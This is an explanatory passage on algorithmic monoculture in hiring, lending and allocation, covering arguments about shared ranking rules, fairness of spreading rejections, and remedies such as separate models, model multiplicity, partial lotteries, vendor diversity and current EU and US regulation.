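Bommasani and colleagues explain the harm through the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's relational egalitarianism, which holds that people in a just society relate to one another as equals. A firm may rank its applicants, and firms in the same sector will often agree about who is best. But if the whole sector uses one ranking, the people at the bottom lose their choice of occupation and the standing that comes from contributing to shared work. They then find it harder to deal with others as equal citizens.

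On this account, the harm depends on a threshold. Being turned down for one job or loan does little damage to a person who has other options, but being turned down for all of them does a great deal. Bommasani and colleagues add that being turned down for most of them may be enough to cause serious harm in some circumstances.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar, Creel and colleagues, 2023) looks at the structure of opportunity as a whole. It borrows the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision that people must get past to reach later opportunities, such as a test or a résumé screen. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and if failing it nearly rules out reaching those opportunities.

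They illustrate this with a society that gives all its rewards to warriors and chooses them by a contest at age 16. Warriors' children win more often because they eat better and get more training. Giving every child the same training would remove that advantage, but a child with a talent for writing or craftsmanship would still have no way to succeed, and neither would a talented fighter whose skills the contest failed to measure.

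Jain and colleagues conclude that severe bottlenecks need attention even when the test is accurate and its purpose legitimate. But they do not require a society to use many algorithms. They imagine a rich society in which one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. This society satisfies their principle because many kinds of people get repeated chances at things they value. A society with ten algorithms that all rewarded the same small group would not satisfy it.

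### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan's main reply is that sharing a rule does not change how many people go without work, which is also true in Peng and Garg's market. In the example, ten people have no job whether the firms share one rule or use ten different ones, and in both cases every firm has passed over all ten people. A separate rule can give a rejected person another chance, but anyone hired that way takes a job that someone else would have had. Bommasani and colleagues accept that some people must fail everywhere when applicants outnumber jobs.

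Sharing a rule can still change how many people have an application read by a recruiter. Suppose each firm's software discards ten of the 100 applications and a recruiter reads the rest. If all ten firms use the same rule, the same ten people never reach a recruiter, whereas with unrelated rules everyone almost certainly reaches at least one. Ten people still end up without a job.

Creel thinks applicants have had a chance only if they reach a human reader. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a sports team that missed the playoffs never had a chance at the championship. They concede that reaching a recruiter can give people confidence or interview practice, and that some may value human consideration for its own sake. But they think reaching a recruiter usually does little for someone who doesn't get the job. Counting jobs can't settle this part of the dispute, because it is about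 the value of being considered by a person.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared rule is more likely to exclude a whole social group. Bias against a group is more likely in one shared rule than in ten separate rules at once, but people can miss out even if no firm ranks them last. If 90 firms each have one vacancy and a different favourite, an applicant they all rank second gets no job.

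If we know nothing about the rules, any particular group of ten people in the example has the same chance of being the ten without jobs, about one in 17 trillion, whether the firms share one rule or use ten different ones. A shared rule is riskier if we know that every available rule puts some group last. If we know that no available rule does this, separate rules are riskier, because only they could still exclude a whole group. These cases concern total exclusion, but a milder bias that lowers a group's scores could still keep its members from getting many jobs, and a shared rule would repeat that bias at every firm.

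The argument from a fixed number of jobs works only where opportunities are scarce. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to college places and, roughly, to loans, but leave medicine and criminal justice for later work. They accept that a shared ranking could exclude more people from film awards, because nothing stops every jury from choosing the same actor. The argument does not cover the rash apps either, because correct diagnoses are not scarce, and nobody else gains one when all three apps fail the same user.

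### Is it fairer to spread rejections?

Even if the number of rejections is fixed, separate rules might share them out more fairly. The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that real applicants have unequal claims because some are better qualified. That answer does not apply to the 100 equal applicants, and it is weak for real applicants whom a firm cannot tell apart.

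Broome also thinks that people with unequal claims should get chances in proportion to their claims. Hedden and Raghavan find this far from obvious, since fairness might require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, defends Broome's view for AI systems and gives algorithmic monoculture as one reason the view is compelling there.

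Hedden and Raghavan argue that even if Broome is right, spreading chances more widely is not always an improvement. Suppose one applicant deserves a 90% chance of getting a job and another deserves a 10% chance. Giving the job outright to the first applicant is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

Spreading rejections matters most over time. Suppose all the jobs in the example end after a year, everyone applies again, and nothing about the applicants has changed. The table shows how many of the ten people who got no job the first time would, on average, miss out again.

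| How the firms rank applicants | Miss out again the next year |
|---|---|
| One fixed rule | 10 of 10 |
| Ten unrelated fixed rules, same hiring order | 10 of 10 |
| Ten unrelated fixed rules, new random hiring order | 4 or 5 of 10 |
| One shared rule that ranks everyone at random each year | 1 of 10 |

Separate rules spread the rejections only if something else varies, such as the hiring order. The order matters because firms that hire later must go further down their lists. The last firm chooses nine of the 19 people who remain, so a different last firm hires different people. But a shared rule that includes chance spreads rejections more widely than ten fixed rules do. This fits Creel's preference for randomisation over a collection of fixed algorithms, and the society Jain and colleagues describe, in which the 1% changes.

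Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would change its ranking in response to new qualifications and recent job performance. They add that separate rules can exclude the same person even when every ranking changes. Suppose one firm ranks three people A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so A and C get jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is still without work.

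But only people with jobs can improve their recent job performance. Jain and colleagues give the example of software that rejects applicants with gaps in their employment, including people who stopped work to look after children or because they were ill. Under such a rule, a person without a job one year is more likely to be without one the next. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* cites research showing that long unemployment harms people. It warns that long unemployment may use up their savings and damage their health, and that repeated rejection may lead some to stop looking for work. Ten people each unemployed for one year may therefore suffer less in total than one person unemployed for ten.

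A firm with its own rule could also penalise gaps, so separate rules help only if some firms judge the gap differently.

### Does it matter that the rule is accurate?

Suppose instead that ten of the 100 applicants are slightly weaker than the rest, and that a perfect rule identifies them. Using ten separate perfect rules would not help these people, because every rule would reject the same ten. They may still object, as people could in the warrior society, to a society that has too few jobs and gives all the jobs to the best candidates.

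Accuracy can make exclusion more persistent. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a system cannot be accurate if its judgements change dramatically while the people it judges stay the same. If separate rules together identify the best applicants more reliably than a shared rule does, employers using separate rules may also hire the same people more consistently from year to year.

Selection rules make mistakes in practice, and merit can then be a reason against sharing one algorithm. In Peng and Garg's simulated market, strong applicants were more likely to miss out on a job under a shared algorithm than with 25 independent firms. If fairness means giving jobs to the people with the strongest claims, the shared algorithm is less fair in that market. Hedden and Raghavan would respond by proposing a shared score that averages many independent assessments, where that is practical.

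A rule's high average accuracy does not help a good applicant whom it misjudges. If firms used separate rules, another firm might recognize that applicant's ability. Creel and Hellman's objection is strongest in this case, because the rule's general usefulness to employers does not show that the applicant deserved to lose every opportunity.

### Effort, gaming and appeal

A shared score could leave people with less control over their lives. An applicant who does badly at one firm can usually practise and try again at the next, but not if the next firm uses the same score. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a well-designed shared algorithm would take account of things people can change, such as education. They add that some of the control people have under separate rules is unfair, because wealthier applicants can afford to send more applications.

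The worry is realistic, since pymetrics's reuse of old game results kept people who had played badly from quickly improving their scores through practice.

A shared rule could also give people too much control, by making it easier to raise their scores without becoming better at the job. Suppose someone applies to ten firms. Coaching for one firm's test raises their score on that test by ten points, while job training raises their score on any firm's test by three. If each firm has its own test, the coaching helps at only one firm, while the training helps at all ten. If all ten firms use the same test, the coaching adds ten points at every firm and the training adds only three.

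Hedden and Raghavan note that separate tests may still encourage gaming, because an applicant who needs only one job could gain more by targeting one firm. They suggest averaging the tests into one shared score. In the example, coaching would then raise the score by one point, and training would raise it by three.

An example from college admissions shows how a shared standard can help some people and hurt others. Suppose half of American colleges accept only the SAT, a standard entrance exam, and the other half accept only its rival, the ACT. A student who can prepare for just one exam can apply to only half the colleges, while one with the time and money to prepare for both can apply to all. If every college starts accepting either exam, the first student can apply everywhere too, and the second loses that advantage.

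A single shared rule may also be easier to challenge. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to detect when outcomes depend directly on one ranking than when they result from many rankings and the order in which firms hire. A successful complaint about a shared rule could correct every firm's decisions at once. But people can challenge a rule only if they can find out what it did. The racial disparities at pymetrics became known only after the vendor gave its records to outside researchers.

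### The chance to prove a rule wrong

Another objection, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling, is that shared errors can go uncorrected. A firm learns whether it underrated someone only by hiring them. If every firm relies on the same low estimate and nobody hires the person, no firm gets the evidence that would correct it.

Suppose a worker succeeds at 70% of tasks, but firms have seen only five results. The worker has a 16% chance of having succeeded at two or fewer of them. If the firms share one record, they all see the same unlucky results. If ten firms each have their own five results, there is almost no chance that all ten sets are that poor, so some firm will probably hire the worker and learn more.

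Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, in which firms always chose the person who looked best. Firms that started with separate records hired better people over time than firms that started with one shared record. By the end, their combined evidence was also a more reliable guide to who the best candidates were. When firms pooled all the separate records into one shared assessment, they hired even better people and learned roughly as much about the candidates as firms that kept their records separate. The comparison favours separate records somewhat, because it assumes that their errors are independent and that firms learn how their rivals' employees perform.

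In practice, many online platforms deliberately show some options they are less sure about to learn more about them. Hedden and Raghavan think this experimentation weakens the objection, but it does not help an applicant whose prospective employers all use software that never takes such risks.

### If human judges already agreed

Creel starts from the premise that different human judges typically make different mistakes. If human recruiters already rejected the same people, replacing them with one algorithm would add less exclusion than she fears.

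The résumé study by Kline and colleagues gives her premise some support. Its invented applicants were much like the 100 in the example, and companies' decisions about them looked independent. But some of those companies may have used algorithms too, and human recruiters may agree more about real applicants, whose accents and appearance they can notice in an interview.

Suppose recruiters at all ten firms rank the same six of the 100 applicants last because of their accents. Those six miss out every year even without a shared algorithm, while the other four people left unemployed can differ from year to year. If the firms adopted an algorithm that ignored accents, the six would initially have the same chance as everyone else, but a fixed ranking would then exclude the same ten people each year. An algorithm that learned from the recruiters' past decisions could keep the six out and permanently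 exclude four others as well.

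## What could reduce the harm, and at what cost?

The cheapest remedies keep the shared data and the shared vendor, and try to stop errors from falling on the same people.

### Several models from one dataset

A vendor with one dataset and three clients can give all three the same model or train a separate model for each. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen and colleagues worked out when separate models protect the people whom the clients judge.

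In their algorithm, the vendor runs the same training procedure *k* times on the same data, with fresh random choices each time (such as the starting weights), and gives each of *k* clients one of the resulting models. This helps with failures caused by those random choices, but not with those caused by the data.

The guarantee therefore requires a training procedure that is not very sensitive to which data it happened to receive. Cohen and colleagues use a property called pointwise replicability. Take two models trained with the same random choices on two independent samples. The procedure is ρ-pointwise replicable if, for any particular person, the two models give the same answer with probability at least 1 − ρ. Let *q* be the probability that a single run fails a particular person, and suppose it is below one half. Then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible samples,

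P(all *k* models fail the person) ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ.

To see why, call the answer that a set of random choices produces on most samples its usual answer. If a set's usual answer is wrong, the set gives the person a wrong answer on at least half of all samples, so at most a fraction 2*q* of sets have a wrong usual answer. On all but a fraction √ρ of samples, at most a fraction √ρ of sets depart from their usual answer. A fresh run on one of these samples therefore fails with probability at most 2*q* + √ρ, and *k* independent runs on it all fail with probability at most (2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ.

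If *q* is 10%, three clients that share one model all fail the person 10% of the time. With three runs and a ρ of 0.0001, they all fail at most 0.9% of the time on 99% of samples. Three models with independent data would all fail 0.1% of the time.

The minimum amount of data a replicable procedure needs grows roughly with 1/ρ², so lowering ρ from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes thousands of times more data. At 0.01, the bound is 2.7%, but it excludes up to 10% of samples, on which all three models might fail. Averaged over all samples, the guarantee is no better than a single model's.

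Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the data between the models unless the vendor wants replicability for other reasons. Splitting a fixed amount of data makes each model less accurate, but it can still reduce joint failures, at least when one of the rules the procedure can learn is perfect. In that case, two models trained on *n* cases each have a joint error rate of at most order *d*/*n*, where *d* measures how complex the rules are. A single model trained on all 2*n* cases can have an error rate of order (*d*/*n*) log(*n*/*d*).

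Splitting does not help a group that is missing from the data. It also makes each client more likely to fail a very small group, such as the 0.1% of the population in the earlier example.

Retraining generally cannot repair a blind spot in a shared foundation model. Suppose half of all foundation models give every product built on them a 40% chance of failing a certain person, and the other half give no chance. If three companies choose their foundation models independently and fine-tune them separately, all three fail that person 0.8% of the time. If they fine-tune separately but share one foundation model, all three fail that person 3.2% of the time.

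### Equally accurate models that disagree

Many prediction problems have a large number of models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and they call the group of models the Rashomon set. Creel and Hellman suggested that each decision-maker pick a model from this set at random, so that one firm's model might accept a person whom another's rejects.

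*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on partly synthetic records designed to resemble those of a real hospital's patients. The models chose patients for a care programme with too few places. Patients qualified if they had at least a set number of chronic illnesses in the following year. The researchers used four methods to produce near-equal models, hundreds with each, and measured how often two models made the same decision about a patient.

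| How the models differed | Same decision |
|---|---|
| Different features | 92–95% |
| Different samples of the training data | 95–97% |
| Training data in a different order | 98–99% |
| Slightly altered weights | 98–99% |

When a quarter of patients could get a place and about a third qualified, 10% to 30% of the qualified patients were chosen by no model, depending on the method. Reordering the data has much the same effect as retraining with new random choices, so the algorithm that Cohen and colleagues propose might add little variety in a case like this.

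The models could have agreed less without being less accurate. Jain, Wang and colleagues also considered every possible selection of patients that contained as many qualified people as the models' selections did. The decisions in two such selections matched for only 69–80% of patients. This comparison overstates what a hospital could achieve, because a hospital does not know in advance who will qualify. Some of the exclusion came from the data. All the models gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, so switching models would not have helped those Black patients.

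Choosing a model at random reduces accuracy only slightly, but *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that the chosen model may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory one available. American lenders and employers may have a legal duty to look for the least discriminatory model, which would conflict with choosing at random.

A rejected applicant might also learn that an equally accurate model would have approved their loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that this gives them grounds to question whether the decision was fair. Some researchers respond by averaging such models or adjusting them until they agree. This makes one lender's decisions less arbitrary, but if every lender did it, decisions could become more alike across lenders.

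### Lotteries for close decisions

Firms can also keep the shared model and add randomness to the decision, as Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. In a partial lottery, the strongest candidates get places outright, and those near the cutoff enter a draw weighted by their scores.

Suppose three firms use the same scores for ten applicants, and each can interview four. A score is the estimated chance that the applicant is suitable. Each firm interviews the two highest scorers, A and B, then draws two of the next four at random.

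| Applicant | Score | Chance at each firm, top four only | Chance at each firm, partial lottery | No interview anywhere, partial lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| C | 62% | 100% | 52% | 11% |
| D | 60% | 100% | 51% | 12% |
| E | 58% | 0% | 49% | 13% |
| F | 56% | 0% | 48% | 14% |
| G, H, I and J | 30% each | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The lottery reduces the number of people who get no interview anywhere from six to an average of 4.5. It also lowers the average number of suitable people among each firm's four interviewees from 2.92 to 2.88, a loss of 1.3%. The firms must hold separate draws, because if the vendor held one draw and sent every firm the result, the same people would miss out at all three.

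The partial lottery does not help G, even if the shared model has badly underrated G. A weighted lottery among all ten applicants would give G about a 26% chance at each firm, but the average number of suitable interviewees would fall to about 2.4. Its results could also seem unfair in another way. Jain, Creel and Wilson illustrate an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker with a case in which a patient with a 1% chance of surviving wins a kidney over one with a 99% chance. A partial lottery avoids this by leaving very strong and very weak claims out of the draw.

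In one of their simulations, a partial lottery lowered expected utility by 2% and reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20% when there were at least three decision-makers. They also used Swiss records to choose unemployed people for extra help, aiming for those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. About 63% of the people chosen by score alone were out of work that long. Drawing lots for half the places lowered that figure by only 0.8%.

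The loss can be even smaller if the lottery is limited to people the models disagree about. Jain, Creel and Wilson trained 11 models on different samples of the Swiss data, gave places to everyone all 11 selected, and drew lots among those only some selected. With one type of model, the lottery filled 32% of the places and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%.

In three of the four settings reported for the hospital test, a lottery for the last quarter of places produced more varied decisions than any of the four ways of varying the model. The lottery reduced the share of chosen patients who qualified by at most about two percentage points.

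Lotteries suit only scarce goods, so they would make no sense for the rash apps. Jain, Creel and Wilson also reject them for criminal trials, where each defendant's case must be decided on its own facts.

### Why a firm has little reason to act alone

A firm that holds a lottery bears the loss, while the benefit goes to applicants such as E and F. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, a firm's choice also has effects on others that the firm doesn't bear. If the best candidate in the worked example is worth $100,000, a firm that follows its rival in switching from recruiters to the algorithm gains about $700, and its rival loses about $2,500.

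A subsidy of slightly more than $700 would persuade one firm to keep its recruiters, and the two firms together would gain more than that. But to set the subsidy, a regulator would have to know how accurate the algorithm and the recruiters are. If the algorithm were the most accurate one in that example, a firm that kept its recruiters would give up about $6,300.

Some remedies need no subsidy because the participants themselves benefit. Firms that make strategic use of a shared score hire more people, and shippers in the simulated freight market gained from knowing how much room each carrier had. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that the models caused the initial agreement on a few carriers, but that whether it lasted depended on the market's institutions. A platform can change those institutions without replacing any model.

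### What a second vendor buys

By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used HireVue, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. One response to this concentration is to encourage more suppliers. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) proposes subsidies for specialised systems trained on less common data, and possibly limits on the dominance of individual models. The main risk it addresses is that future models will learn from the output of models that are all alike.

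New base models are expensive, and variety alone may not make them worth using. In the résumé simulation described earlier, accuracy helped firms more than extra variety did.

Interoperability would let companies switch models easily. Hopkins and colleagues explain that developers build products around the quirks of a particular model, and that model companies strengthen this dependence by bundling in their own tools. Common interfaces would weaken this dependence, but they would also make it easier for every company to move to the same model. They therefore help a company leave a bad supplier more reliably than they increase the variety of models in use.

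Large buyers could instead ask for products whose errors are independent. Buying from a second vendor does not guarantee this, since the two products may share a base model or training data, or fail on the same cases for other reasons. Suppose a company's tool makes 1,000 mistakes a year in 10,000 cases, and a second tool is just as accurate. If their errors are independent, the second tool gets 900 of those 1,000 cases right. If both tools are wrong on 600 cases, it gets only 400 right. If each mistake it exposes saves $50 after the cost of checking, the second tool is worth $45,000 a year in the first case and $20,000 in the second. At a price of $30,000 a year, it pays for itself only in the first case.

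A procurement rule could require vendors to disclose their base models and main data sources, and to run their products on the same past cases so that the buyer can count how often they fail on the same ones. The buyer would have to repeat the test whenever a vendor changed its base model. Such testing is feasible for tasks with known answers but much harder in hiring, because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

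### What current law covers

The European Union's AI Act classes software for recruiting and selecting staff as high-risk. Its duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The duties for hiring software now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026.

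Even when the high-risk duties apply, they will govern each system separately and will not require anyone to check whether different employers' systems reject the same people. The Act provides for a database of high-risk systems and for monitoring them after they reach the market. Regulators could use both to trace shared components if companies had to report which components they use.

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, does not address similarity across firms. Its audits compare selection rates between groups, so every employer could pass even if they all rejected the same person. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* cites research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers can decide whether it covers them.

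In American federal law, the four-fifths rule applies to individual jobs. But a 2025 executive order put the legal theory behind the rule under review, and its future is unclear.

### Finding the people whom everyone rejects

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* recommends that auditors test each position separately, because pooled figures hid the racial disparities at pymetrics. Separate testing means smaller samples and more tests. If an auditor tested 1,000 fair positions at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 would show a significant difference by chance, so auditors must correct for these false positives. Separate tests would still not detect when many employers reject the same person, since each test covers only one position.

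Finding people whom every employer rejects requires linking each person's results across employers. US employers with at least 100 staff already report the make-up of their workforce to the government, but only as totals. Discrimination law also gives agencies authority over characteristics such as race, age and gender, but people rejected by every employer may have none of these in common.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* suggests that regulators measure the similarity of models directly, as an early warning. Market shares are a poor substitute for this measurement, because several vendors can build similar models from the same base and a single vendor can build varied models for its clients. Regulators would have to choose a baseline, and the result could depend heavily on that choice.

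Concentration still deserves monitoring for other reasons. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* points out that a long outage at HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers, and that competitors who pool data through one vendor may compete less for staff.

The paper suggests that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which can show one applicant's results at many employers. Where privacy concerns prevent linking records, agencies could look for longer job searches in existing labour surveys. This would intrude less, but it could not show whether algorithms caused the longer searches.

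Researchers need similar access. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* asks legislators to consider a similar duty for hiring vendors. Pymetrics voluntarily shared its records for that study, and the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.
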